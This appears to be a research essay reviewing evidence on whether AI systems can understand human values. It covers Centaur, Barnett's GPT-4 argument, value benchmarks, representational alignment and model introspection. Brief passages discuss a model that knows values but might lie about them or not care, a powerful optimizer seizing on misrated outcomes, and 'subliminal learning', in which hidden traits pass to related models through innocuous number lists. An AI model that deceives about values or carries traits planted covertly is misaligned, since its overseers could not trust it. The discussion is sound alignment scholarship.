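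Most of these experiments also reveal little about values. In a typical one, a person repeatedly picks one of two slot machines to earn points. Everyone wants the points, but people differ in how they learn which machine gives more. In inverse reinforcement learning terms, the experimenter supplies the reward and Centaur predicts the planner. Predicting the planner helps with inferring values, but it isn't the same as predicting which of two outcomes someone would prefer. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur also did well on further tests of moral decisions and economic games, which came closer to measuring preferences.

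Predicting one choice at a time can also be too easy a test. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap halfway through. A program that always predicts that the player will repeat her last choice gets most choices right, and is wrong mainly around the swap. But if that program plays the game itself, it may keep choosing the same machine long after the odds have swapped.

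When the researchers had Centaur play this game, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed machines. Plain Llama was worse at predicting choices but played more like the simulated learner the researchers used as a stand-in for people. In another game, Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not explore more when it had more turns left, whereas people do. Binz and colleagues had reported that it explored much as people do in that game, though the two teams measured exploration differently. On a card-sorting test outside its training, Centaur predicted people less well than a specialised model did.

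In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed information from Centaur's input on the four tasks where it had done best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four without the instructions, and on two when its input was only the sequence of keys a person had pressed. That sequence did not show what the person was choosing between, so Centaur must have relied on patterns in it, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

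Liu and Ding also replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time. Centaur kept predicting people's real choices fairly well, which they take as a sign that it doesn't understand instructions. This part of their argument is weak, because Centaur's input showed that the person had often pressed other keys, and a good observer would conclude that she wasn't following the order. The test with only the key presses is more serious, because it shows that an observer can predict choices quite well without knowing anything about what they were for. Centaur did predict better with the full text, so it was also using some of the text besides the key presses.

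### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

Well before language models could do any of this, AI safety researchers argued about how hard it would be to get human values into a machine. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, a man whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and a genie throws her out of it. The man hadn't specified that he wanted her alive and unhurt, and he would have needed to add many other conditions. Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used an example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse gets a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room.

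In 2023, Barnett pointed out in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 generally does what people mean, unlike the genie or the broom, and gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. He concluded that specifying human values is easier than Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger had suggested.

Barnett's argument depends on a distinction between understanding values and giving a usable account of them. The swindler who knows which heirloom Ruth would pay most to recover understands her values, but he might lie about them or say nothing, so she couldn't use him to write a will. Barnett's "value identification problem" is to produce something people can consult, which takes a description of an outcome and estimates how highly people would rate it. He thought GPT-4 was close to doing this as well as an average person, at least for outcomes that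 can be described in text. He didn't claim that GPT-4 had solved the further problem of getting a machine to care about those judgements.

Soares, Yudkowsky and Bensinger replied that they had always expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to know what people want, and had worried that it wouldn't care. Soares thinks that getting a powerful AI to pursue any chosen goal is harder than choosing the goal. Barnett accepts that they never said AI would fail to understand human values. But he maintains that they expected both choosing the goal and getting an AI to pursue it to be difficult, and quotes Soares's statement that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

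Soares also thinks that answering ethical questions as well as a person does is not enough. People can easily approve or disapprove of ordinary outcomes, but a powerful system would search through extraordinary ones. A model's ratings might match Ruth's on all but one outcome in 10,000, and wrongly mark those few as wonderful. She could question it for weeks without noticing. A system that searched a million outcomes for the one with the highest rating would find about 100 of these mistakes, and might well choose one.

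Barnett objects that this standard is much higher than the one in the older essays. Yudkowsky had written about capturing the judgements the wisher would make, and nobody can reliably judge such strange outcomes. Barnett and Soares are partly discussing different things. Soares describes what a machine would need to pursue human values safely with great power. An observer can fall far short of that and still understand those values as well as people understand each other's.

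One of Barnett's critics recalled predicting in 2021 or 2022 that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions, so GPT-4's answers were no surprise. Another participant replied that Barnett was comparing 2023 with 2007, and that people had already seen GPT-3 by 2021. The critic's prediction therefore doesn't show what anyone expected before language models existed.

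Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people in general science. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised someone's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". But GPT-4 could follow a great many English sentences and was nowhere near able to control the Earth. If the remark had been right, no machine could have followed what people say about their values until it was nearly a superintelligence, and the hardness claim would have been close to true in practice.

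Barnett relied on general experience with GPT-4 and reported no accuracy scores. But both sides of this dispute accept that GPT-4 could judge ordinary cases, so neither side supports the claim that another mind's values are hard to understand.

### Knowing without caring

Barnett quotes an older paper from Soares's institute that uses a human example to show the gap between knowing and caring. People know that natural selection favoured sexual pleasure because it led to reproduction, but they don't conclude that contraceptives are wrong, because this knowledge gives them no reason to make reproduction their own goal.

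A language model has to represent values that it doesn't share. To predict the next sentence of a novel, it has to keep track of what both the hero and the swindler want, and it can't share both sets of values because they conflict. Later training makes a model answer in a helpful and considerate way, and it may come to care about being helpful and considerate. But its ability to predict considerate people isn't evidence that it cares, since it could also predict the swindler.

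A single question about a dilemma can mix up what a model knows with what it would do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates them by asking each model three questions about the same situation: whether it would be right to report what happened, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. A model might answer that reporting is right, that most people wouldn't do it, and that it would. The first two answers could predict human judgement and behaviour very well. The third is only the model's statement about itself and, like its answers about its own preferences, would need checking against what it does when it has to act.

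Researchers have also looked for moral knowledge inside models. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) compared moral cases with prudential ones, in which the same harm falls on the person who acts instead of on someone else. In all 14 models, the internal activity contained enough information for a simple program to tell the two apart. But removing the components that seemed to handle moral judgements weakened the models' preferences on questions about other norms at least as much as on moral questions, so those components weren't specifically moral.

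This makes Barnett's idea of a usable account harder to carry out by examining a model's internals. If models had a separate component for moral judgement, people might be able to read values from it without trusting what the model writes. These components don't appear to be specific to moral judgement, though other methods might still find one that is.

### Values that nobody has shown

People care about many things that have never happened to them, so an observer can't wait for evidence about every outcome. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) defines the value generalisation problem as the task of predicting the rest of a person's values from a limited sample. For example, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had the chance to show it by running away from one.

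He doubts that statistics alone can solve the problem. A music service can predict which new songs someone will like because millions of people have listened to similar songs. But many choices depend on personal circumstances that few others share, and some outcomes have no precedent, such as a new technology or a new kind of catastrophe. A more powerful AI can bring about more such outcomes, so it needs to predict values in the cases where it has the least data.

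People manage this routinely. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably wants, such as staying healthy. Many values are instrumental, meaning that someone wants one thing because it helps bring about another, so an observer can infer new values from ones it already knows. His formula for the value of an outcome o is:

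V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every outcome x that o affects

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is how much better or worse she expects things to go with respect to x if o happens than if it doesn't. His example is Miriam, who is deciding whether to get a flu vaccine. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0, and she thinks her risk of flu without the vaccine is 10%.

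| Miriam's beliefs and feelings | r(vaccination) | Impact on flu | V(vaccination) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks the vaccine cuts her risk to 4% | 0 | −4 − (−10) = 6 | 6 |
| She thinks the vaccine does nothing | 0 | −10 − (−10) = 0 | 0 |
| She thinks it cuts her risk to 4%, but dreads needles | −8 | 6 | −2 |

An observer that only watched Miriam get vaccinated might conclude that she likes vaccinations. It could then wrongly expect her to want a second, pointless dose, and would have no reason to expect her to avoid a coughing colleague. An observer that knew why she got vaccinated would make neither mistake. De Font-Reaulx thinks standard inverse reinforcement learning encourages this kind of error, because a list of how much someone values each outcome leaves out how the outcomes are connected.

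The formula shows how an observer could predict values without sharing them, but some difficulty remains. The observer has to know what Miriam believes about vaccines, since her beliefs change the answer as much as her feelings do. The observer also needs r for anything she would value for its own sake, which the rest of the formula doesn't supply. If someone invented a completely new kind of art, knowing that Ruth wants to stay healthy wouldn't help predict whether she would enjoy it.

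De Font-Reaulx's contrast between statistics and reasoning is also less sharp for language models than for a music service. Developers train language models statistically, but on text in which people often explain why they want things. A model could learn from this text that people avoid flu because it makes them miserable, and apply the same pattern to a disease that nobody has caught yet. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether models do this reliably.

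Some people think that only human minds can extend human values to unfamiliar cases, because there is no record of what people want in situations nobody has faced. Others reply that human values are a pattern that exists apart from any particular brain, so another kind of mind could extend it. They point to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and were wiser. The AI might not need to simulate people to do this. Those who hold the first view answer that even this proposal depends on facts about how humans would change.

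Both sides could be right. A prediction can be about humans even if no human makes it. But human values are still difficult to predict, because people form some of their values by trying things and changing their minds, as mink seem to come to want a pool only after swimming in one. To predict how Ruth would rank something entirely new, an observer may have to predict how the experience would change her, and even a complete record of her current preferences may not be enough for that.

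### Deep values and surface preferences

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI systems can distinguish what a person values from what merely coincides with it in their choices. They describe a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment, all of whom happen to be family doctors. If the patient now has to choose between a specialist who explains things well and a family doctor who doesn't, an assistant that has learned only that the patient chooses family doctors will wrongly recommend the family doctor.

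The benchmark creates such coincidences deliberately. It shows a model 5, 20 or 40 choices by a user who always picks, for example, an AI tool that avoids harming people and uses formal language over one that is fair and uses informal language. The model then has to predict whether the user will choose a tool that avoids harm but uses informal language or one that is fair but uses formal language. It has generalised the deep value if it predicts the tool that avoids harm, and the surface preference if it predicts the formal one.

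Predictions by nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta followed the deep value only 30% of the time on average. Every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. The rate varied by value, from below average for keeping promises to 51% for tradition.

These results are less damning than they look, because the score measures the models' prior about users more than their ability to learn. In the examples, the value and the style predict the user's choices equally well, so the examples don't show which one she cares about. A perfect reasoner who started out 70% confident that the user was choosing by style would still be 70% confident after 40 examples. The models' results follow this pattern, since the rate stayed at 30% or 31% however many examples they saw.

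That prior might be a bad one, but we can't tell without seeing what people predict from the same examples, and the main experiment didn't include a human baseline. In a separate check, people who knew which value the user put first predicted her choice correctly in 91% of 200 trials. But they didn't have to work out the value, and the researchers hadn't yet swapped the pairs. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the option with the deep value isn't always reasonable, and that real values and styles seldom go together so perfectly.

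In a follow-up experiment, the researchers explicitly told the models to go by the deep value, but the rate rose only to 33%. The models no longer had to guess what kind of thing mattered, yet they still mostly chose the wrong option. They did well when told exactly which values the options represented, so they seem to have had trouble working out the value from examples. Asking them to reason in writing first lowered the rate to 25%, apparently because they often focused on the surface features.

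So these models could recognise a value when someone named it, but often failed to find it in a person's choices. Benson-Tilsen's argument predicts roughly this kind of failure in new cases. But nobody gave people the same test, so the failure might not be specific to machines. Newer, much more capable models may also do better.

### Whether human text explains the success

The main objection to treating language models as very different from human minds is that they learned from human writing. A model that has absorbed human concepts and habits of thought may not be very different from the people it is predicting. Its success would then confirm the undisputed point that a mind with human patterns of thought can understand humans.

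Memorised answers probably don't explain much of the models' success. Ratings of some everyday behaviours have been in print since the 1970s, but probably few people have written down how appropriate it is to do a jigsaw puzzle in a lift. Binz and colleagues found no sign that Llama had memorised their experiments before the extra training.

More plausibly, the models have learned to think somewhat as people do. In one test by Binz and colleagues, Centaur predicted what players would do in four economic games. It was right 64% of the time about human players, but only 35% of the time about an artificial agent whose overall statistics matched the humans'. The people in the original experiment had shown the same pattern. Centaur seems to have acquired a human-like prior, which helps it predict humans but misleads it about other agents.

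This bias need not come from the model's design. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) criticises Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition, partly because the same method could in principle fit data from any source, including non-human ones. The criticism is meant to show that Centaur doesn't explain the human mind. But if it is correct, the underlying model isn't specially suited to human thought, and would have learned to imitate the artificial agent if the researchers had trained it on that agent's behaviour instead.

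The models' mistakes also suggest that they aren't simply imagining themselves in a person's place. Someone who imagined sitting in a pew would probably think of the hymn book, and someone who imagined being at home would see nothing wrong with waving to a friend. The errors look like those of an observer that has read a lot about churches and bedrooms but has never been in one. The predictions may come from a mixture of human-like patterns and general regularities in text, and accuracy scores can't separate the two.

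Even if the objection is entirely right, it supports the similarity claim more than the hardness claim. If language models predict people by running something like human thought, they would be using a form of empathic inference, and similarity would matter just as the similarity claim says. But they would have acquired that similarity by learning, with an architecture very different from a brain's. That counts against the hardness claim, because an ordinary training process produced a fairly good observer despite the difference.

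The models learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, while a child learns what her family wants from much less. This fits the claim that a mind similar to ours needs less data to learn our values. The child also has a body and a home, though, so architecture isn't the only difference between them. The models also had help from people's explanations of their values in the text, which contain assumptions that behaviour alone can't supply.

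A defender of the hardness claim could therefore adopt a narrower version, that understanding another mind may be superintelligence-hard only when the two minds share neither an architecture nor a large body of explanations that one of them can learn from. Language models provide no evidence against that version, but it is a different claim because it attributes the difficulty partly to missing records. An alien with access to our libraries could presumably do what AI developers have done, but people who had only watched the alien from a distance could not do the same with the alien's values.

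Researchers could find out how much the models depend on copying by limiting the training text. Soares has suggested training a model only on text up to the end of 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the models foreseen at the time to come up with the indirect approaches that people have since proposed, such as coherent extrapolated volition. But this tests original philosophy, and most people would fail too. A fairer test of understanding would be to ask the same model how people today rank outcomes that hardly anyone had considered in 1990, such as letting parents follow a teenager's location on her phone. The researchers could compare its predictions with real answers, and with the predictions of people with equally little information about the intervening years.

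## Experiments that vary how alike observer and observed are

Restricting a model's training text is one way to control how much it has in common with people. Researchers can control similarity more directly by varying how human-like a learning program's concepts are, or by comparing how well a model predicts itself with how well an unrelated model predicts it. These experiments come much closer to holding everything else fixed than comparisons between people and mink do.

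### Measuring how alike two systems are

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, imagine a sixteenth-century alchemist meeting a modern chemist. Both have human brains and know the same materials, but they sort them so differently that the alchemist would probably learn little from watching the chemist's experiment. The two have low representational alignment, which is the degree to which two systems judge the same things to be similar.

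To measure it, researchers ask both systems how similar the items in each pair are, and then correlate the answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth and a program each put six pairs of actions in order, from most similar to least:

| Pair of actions | Ruth's order | Program's order | Difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal a coin / refuse to pay a taxi driver | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Buy a coffee / take a break | 2 | 4 | 4 |
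| Refuse to pay a taxi driver / buy a coffee | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Steal a coin / buy a coffee | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Refuse to pay a taxi driver / take a break | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Steal a coin / take a break | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Spearman's correlation, the usual measure of how well two orders of n items agree, is 1 − 6 × (sum of the squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)). Here the squared differences sum to 16, so the alignment is 1 − 96/210, or about 0.54. Identical orders score 1, and unrelated orders score about 0.

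The program seems to group actions by whether they involve money, while Ruth groups them by whether they are decent. This would matter if the program had to learn her values. Given that she disapproved of stealing a coin, it would predict that she was more likely to disapprove of buying a coffee than of cheating a taxi driver.

The method needs only answers, so it works on people and on programs of any design. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, a 2023 survey by Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, cautions that the method does not settle whether two systems hold the same information about the world. The method also covers only one part of a cognitive architecture, since two minds could agree about what resembles what and still differ in their emotions or their ways of planning.

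### Learning values with more or less human concepts

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, ran a nearly ideal test of the similarity claim. They gave one learning program many different sets of similarity ratings and measured how well it learned what people approve of.

The researchers started with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or taking a cheat day after a month of hard exercise. Two hundred people rated how similar the actions were. Another two hundred each rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten scales, which included morality, fairness, loyalty and enjoyability.

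On each of 1,000 turns, the program chose one of ten actions and received a score close to people's average rating for it. It predicted the score of an action it hadn't tried from the scores of actions that were close to it according to the program's similarity ratings. It practised on 25 of the actions, then stopped learning and chose among the 25 it had never tried. Wynn and colleagues counted a choice as bad if people had rated the action below 50.

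The similarity ratings came from 20 language models, including GPT-4 and old programs that turn sentences into lists of numbers. Their alignment with people's ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, so even the most human-like model was far from matching people.

More human-like ratings generally improved performance. For morality, alignment correlated at 0.63 with the average score on new actions and at −0.69 with the number of bad choices. For eight of the other values, the correlation with the average score was between 0.23 and 0.61. It was weakest for enjoyability, which is arguably the closest of the ten to what a person wants for its own sake. The exception was an action's difficulty, where alignment didn't help with new actions. The researchers suspect this is because difficulty depends too much on the individual.

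The advantage was smaller while the program was still learning. For morality and three other values, the programs with more human-like ratings made slightly more bad choices at this stage. Wynn and colleagues found that most of these extra bad choices fell just below 50, the cutoff for counting a choice as bad, and that the same programs made far fewer severely bad choices.

Better language models might give more human-like similarity ratings and also be more useful for some other reason. To check this, the researchers gradually shifted each model's ratings towards people's, and the program's performance improved. This makes it more likely that the ratings affected performance.

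A correlation doesn't show how much better an observer becomes. A control experiment gives a clearer idea, because it compared people's own similarity ratings with ratings based only on the length of each description:

| Value to learn | Similarity ratings | Average score on new actions | Bad choices in 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | People's | 71 | 18 |
| Morality | Length of description | 52 | 438 |
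| Fairness | People's | 85 | 3 |
| Fairness | Length of description | 51 | 430 |
| Enjoyability | People's | 60 | 398 |
| Enjoyability | Length of description | 42 | 578 |

The advantage is very large for morality and fairness, but the comparison is extreme, since the number of letters in a description has almost nothing to do with the action. For enjoyability, even a program with people's own ratings chose badly about 40% of the time. Human concepts also didn't help when the researchers rewarded the program for choosing long descriptions. In that case, it did better during practice with the ratings based on length.

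Some simple mathematics explains why similarity ratings matter most in new cases. Suppose the program knows the scores of two actions and has to predict a third, on a scale where 0 is neutral. If the new action is equally similar to both known ones, one standard learning method predicts:

Predicted score = c × (sum of the two known scores) / (1 + k)

Here c is the similarity between the new action and each known one, and k is the similarity between the two known ones. Suppose Ruth scores the known actions −2 and −3, and by her own sense of similarity c is 0.6 and k is 0.5. The prediction is then 0.6 × (−5) / 1.5 = −2. A program that sets c to 0.3 predicts −1, which is half as bad. A program that instead sets k too low by the same amount, at 0.2, predicts −2.5, which is half as large an error.

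The experiment had the same pattern. For morality, alignment correlated with scores on new actions at 0.77 when Wynn and colleagues measured it between practised and new actions, but at 0.50 when they measured it among the practised actions alone. This supports part of Benson-Tilsen's argument that a dissimilar observer can cope in familiar situations and then fail in new ones.

In another 2,300-plus simulated runs, the researchers started with perfect similarity ratings and scrambled them by varying amounts. The program performed worse as alignment fell, and below a certain point it did worse than a program that treated every action as unrelated. An observer with badly mistaken concepts may therefore be better off not generalising at all. However, these simulations exaggerate the benefit of alignment, because the researchers calculated the perfect ratings from the same scores the program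 had to learn.

The advantage nearly disappeared when language models played the game themselves. Nine models read the earlier actions and scores as text and picked the next action. Alignment correlated only weakly with their average score (0.10) and with their number of bad choices (−0.16). All nine averaged fewer than three bad choices, and most averaged less than one. Yet GPT-4's similarity ratings had a correlation of only about 0.40 with people's. The models had probably learned in training which of these actions people disapprove of, so the game hardly tested their ability to learn values. But their success shows that an observer can predict moral ratings very well without organising the actions as people do.

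### When being more alike doesn't help

Sucholutsky and Griffiths found a roughly U-shaped relationship between how human-like image-recognition programs are and how well they learn new categories. They compared 491 programs with more than 425,000 similarity judgements by 1,200 people, then tested how well each program learned new categories from 1 to 80 examples of each. The most human-like programs did best, as the similarity claim predicts, but the least human-like did better than those in the middle.

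Some of the gaps were large. On photographs that commonly fool image programs, the five most human-like programs named the object correctly 60% of the time, compared with 31% for the five least human-like and 10% for five of average human-likeness. These figures don't correct for how good the programs were in general, but the main analysis does.

They had predicted the U from information theory. Suppose Ruth can see an object that a program can't, and describes it by answering questions such as whether it is more like a cup or a bowl. The program interprets her answers using its own sense of similarity. If the two disagree on a fraction e of such questions, each answer carries at most this many bits:

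1 + e × log₂(e) + (1 − e) × log₂(1 − e)

| How often they disagree | Bits per answer | Answers needed, compared with perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | the same |
| 10% of the time | 0.53 | 1.9 times as many |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 times as many |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 times as many |

An observer that disagrees with Ruth 90% of the time does as well as one that disagrees 10% of the time, because it can reverse her answers. It first has to notice that her answers are usually the opposite of its own, which it can do by comparing their answers on objects they have both seen.

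If this is right, to understand another mind, an observer needs to be able to predict that mind's judgements from its own. Resembling the other mind is only one way to do this, so greater likeness does not always make understanding easier. The left side of the U is little help in understanding an alien, though, because an alien's sense of similarity is more likely to be unrelated to ours than exactly opposite, and unrelated is the worst case in the table.

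The evidence for the left side of the U is also weaker than the theory suggests. The theory puts the bottom of the U where two systems agree only by chance, but the statistical test put it at the average program, which may not be the same place. The result might also depend largely on particular program designs. All the BEiT programs had very low alignment and learned quickly, while nearly all the MobileNet programs had low to medium alignment and learned slowly. BEiT programs might be good learners for reasons unrelated to their low alignment with people.

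Alignment predicted about 20% of the variation in how well programs learned from a single example, a moderate effect. The programs labelled pictures, so the experiment tested how well they learned human categories rather than values. The result doesn't contradict the experiment on moral judgements, because the scrambled ratings in that experiment ranged from perfectly aligned to roughly unrelated, which covers only the right side of the U-shaped curve.

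### Models that predict themselves

The observer most like a model is the model itself. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this likeness helps a model predict its own behaviour. The researchers asked language models how they would behave in imagined situations, such as what the second letter of their answer to a question would be, or whether they would pick the option that made more money. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then asked each model the original question and checked whether its prediction was right.

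They trained Llama 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Then they did the reverse. On new sets of questions, each model was better at predicting itself:

| Whose behaviour | Accuracy when Llama 70B predicts | Accuracy when GPT-4o predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B's | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o's | 36.6% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behavior more accurately than the other model did, by 13 to 17 percentage points. One model's greater ability can't explain this, because both models had the advantage. More data didn't remove it either, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

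That plateau, where a capable observer got stuck well below the accuracy of a similar one, gives the hardness claim less support than it appears to, because the observer had to answer instantly and from memory. Binder and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to know what a model would do can simply run it. An observer with a copy of Llama could get nearly every answer right without any insight into the model.

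The researchers suggest that a model predicts itself by working out internally what it would answer and then reading off its second letter. This would be empathic inference with no difference between the two minds to correct for. They didn't test the mechanism directly, but the models' failures are consistent with it. Models couldn't predict the main character's name in a story they would write, perhaps because they can't work through a whole story internally when they have to answer at once.

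The advantage also disappeared for a more general tendency, whether Llama would change its answer when challenged. Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 76.5% of the time. Such tendencies are closer to values than the second letter of a word is, so the advantage of 13 to 17 points may overstate how much similarity helps with understanding values.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, questioned whether these models have special access to themselves. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so each might predict itself better only because it is more like itself than like the other. Song and colleagues therefore tested 21 models of varying similarity, including some that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training.

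The researchers asked each model which of two sentences was better English, and compared its answers with the probabilities that it and the other models gave to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched its twin's. The correlations never exceeded 0.25, and for unrelated models they were only about 0.03 lower than for the model itself. A second experiment, on predicting words, showed the same pattern.

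This is a problem for the idea that models introspect, but not for the similarity claim, which predicts that a twin will do about as well as the model itself. However, it suggests that the advantage of similarity can be tiny. The two studies also tested different things, because Song and colleagues did not train the models to predict themselves.

Researchers also disagree about what should count as introspection. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspection if the internal state it describes helped cause it. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply that someone who learns from a thermometer that she has a fever isn't introspecting. They require introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with equal or less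 computation.

One experiment tested whether four models could judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Models that had just written a "crazy" sentence nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting. The models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, so being the same system gave no advantage here.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes privileged access as a matter of debate and reports that its own results neither support it nor rule it out in models without extra training.

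### Models that explain internal states

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, compared observers that received a model's internal states directly. If a certain state occurs when the model reads "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", for example, a good explanation of it is "city names". The researchers trained several models to explain the states of Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on new states of the kind they had practised on and on a different kind:

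| Observer | Practised kind | Different kind |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another family | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| The larger relative, after learning a conversion | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copying the explanation of the nearest known state | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The two columns use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a column. A close relative did as well as the model itself, which again suggests that similarity matters more than being the same system. Qwen was only about 6 points behind on the practised kind, but on the different kind it scored less than half as much as Llama and did worse than simple copying. This is the clearest case so far of a dissimilar observer that looks competent until the situation changes.

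The largest model scored lowest of the trained observers, so greater ability didn't make up for the mismatch. When the researchers first used ordinary web text to teach the larger model a simple conversion between its own states and the smaller model's, its score on the different kind of state nearly tripled. Much of its difficulty therefore lay in translation, which ordinary training could make easier.

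However, these observers had unusual access to the internal states of the systems they observed. Ruth can't feed Daniel's brain activity into her own brain, and an observer that sees only behaviour has no internal states to convert. The results may therefore be more relevant to whether researchers can use one AI system to interpret another than to whether people can understand an alien.

### Traits that pass between related models

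In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues describe a stranger effect of similarity. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those lists, which never mentioned owls. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training.

The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different origins. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps explain why. If two models start with the same internal settings, training the second on anything the first writes will tend to move the second's settings towards the first's, as long as the training step is small enough. Training on the numbers passes on the trait only to a model in which the same adjustments have the same effects.

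This advantage is close to all or nothing, but it helps the second model acquire a preference rather than understand one. The second model's own preferences changed. It didn't have to predict what the first would choose, and nothing suggests that it inferred the first model's love of owls. In Yudkowsky's terms this is closer to sympathy than to empathy. The swindler is the reverse case, because he understands a preference without sharing it. If asked to guess the first model's favourite animal, the second might be right by naming its own, but it would give the same answer about a stranger who hated owls.

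### Whether different systems become alike

Differences between minds would be less of an obstacle if different systems tend to develop similar concepts. Sucholutsky and Griffiths cite work by Moschella and colleagues in which many models trained on the same data arranged it in similar ways, despite differences in design. If this holds widely, two minds with different architectures might agree about which things are alike because they learned about the same world.

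The evidence about people and machines is less encouraging. According to Muttenthaler and colleagues, image programs that recognise objects better often match human similarity judgements less well, and leading language models at the time of the survey missed important features of how people organise concepts. So more capable systems aren't reliably more human-like. But one study in the survey found that a simple learned conversion could greatly reduce the gap between image programs and people, much as a conversion helped the larger Llama model.

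Learning to convert between two systems usually requires examples of which items correspond. Goldstone and Rogosky showed in 2002 that the pattern of similarities within each system can be enough to match them without such examples. Suppose people and aliens each have a concept that is similar to two others that are unlike each other. That shared pattern is a clue that the concepts correspond, even if nobody can translate a word. Later work that Muttenthaler and colleagues describe suggests that everyday concepts have enough structure to be matched this way.

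The method would fail if the aliens' concepts had a different structure, and nobody has been able to try it on a mind that didn't develop on Earth. Even with a perfect match, an observer would learn only what the aliens' choices were about and would still have to learn how they ranked the outcomes.
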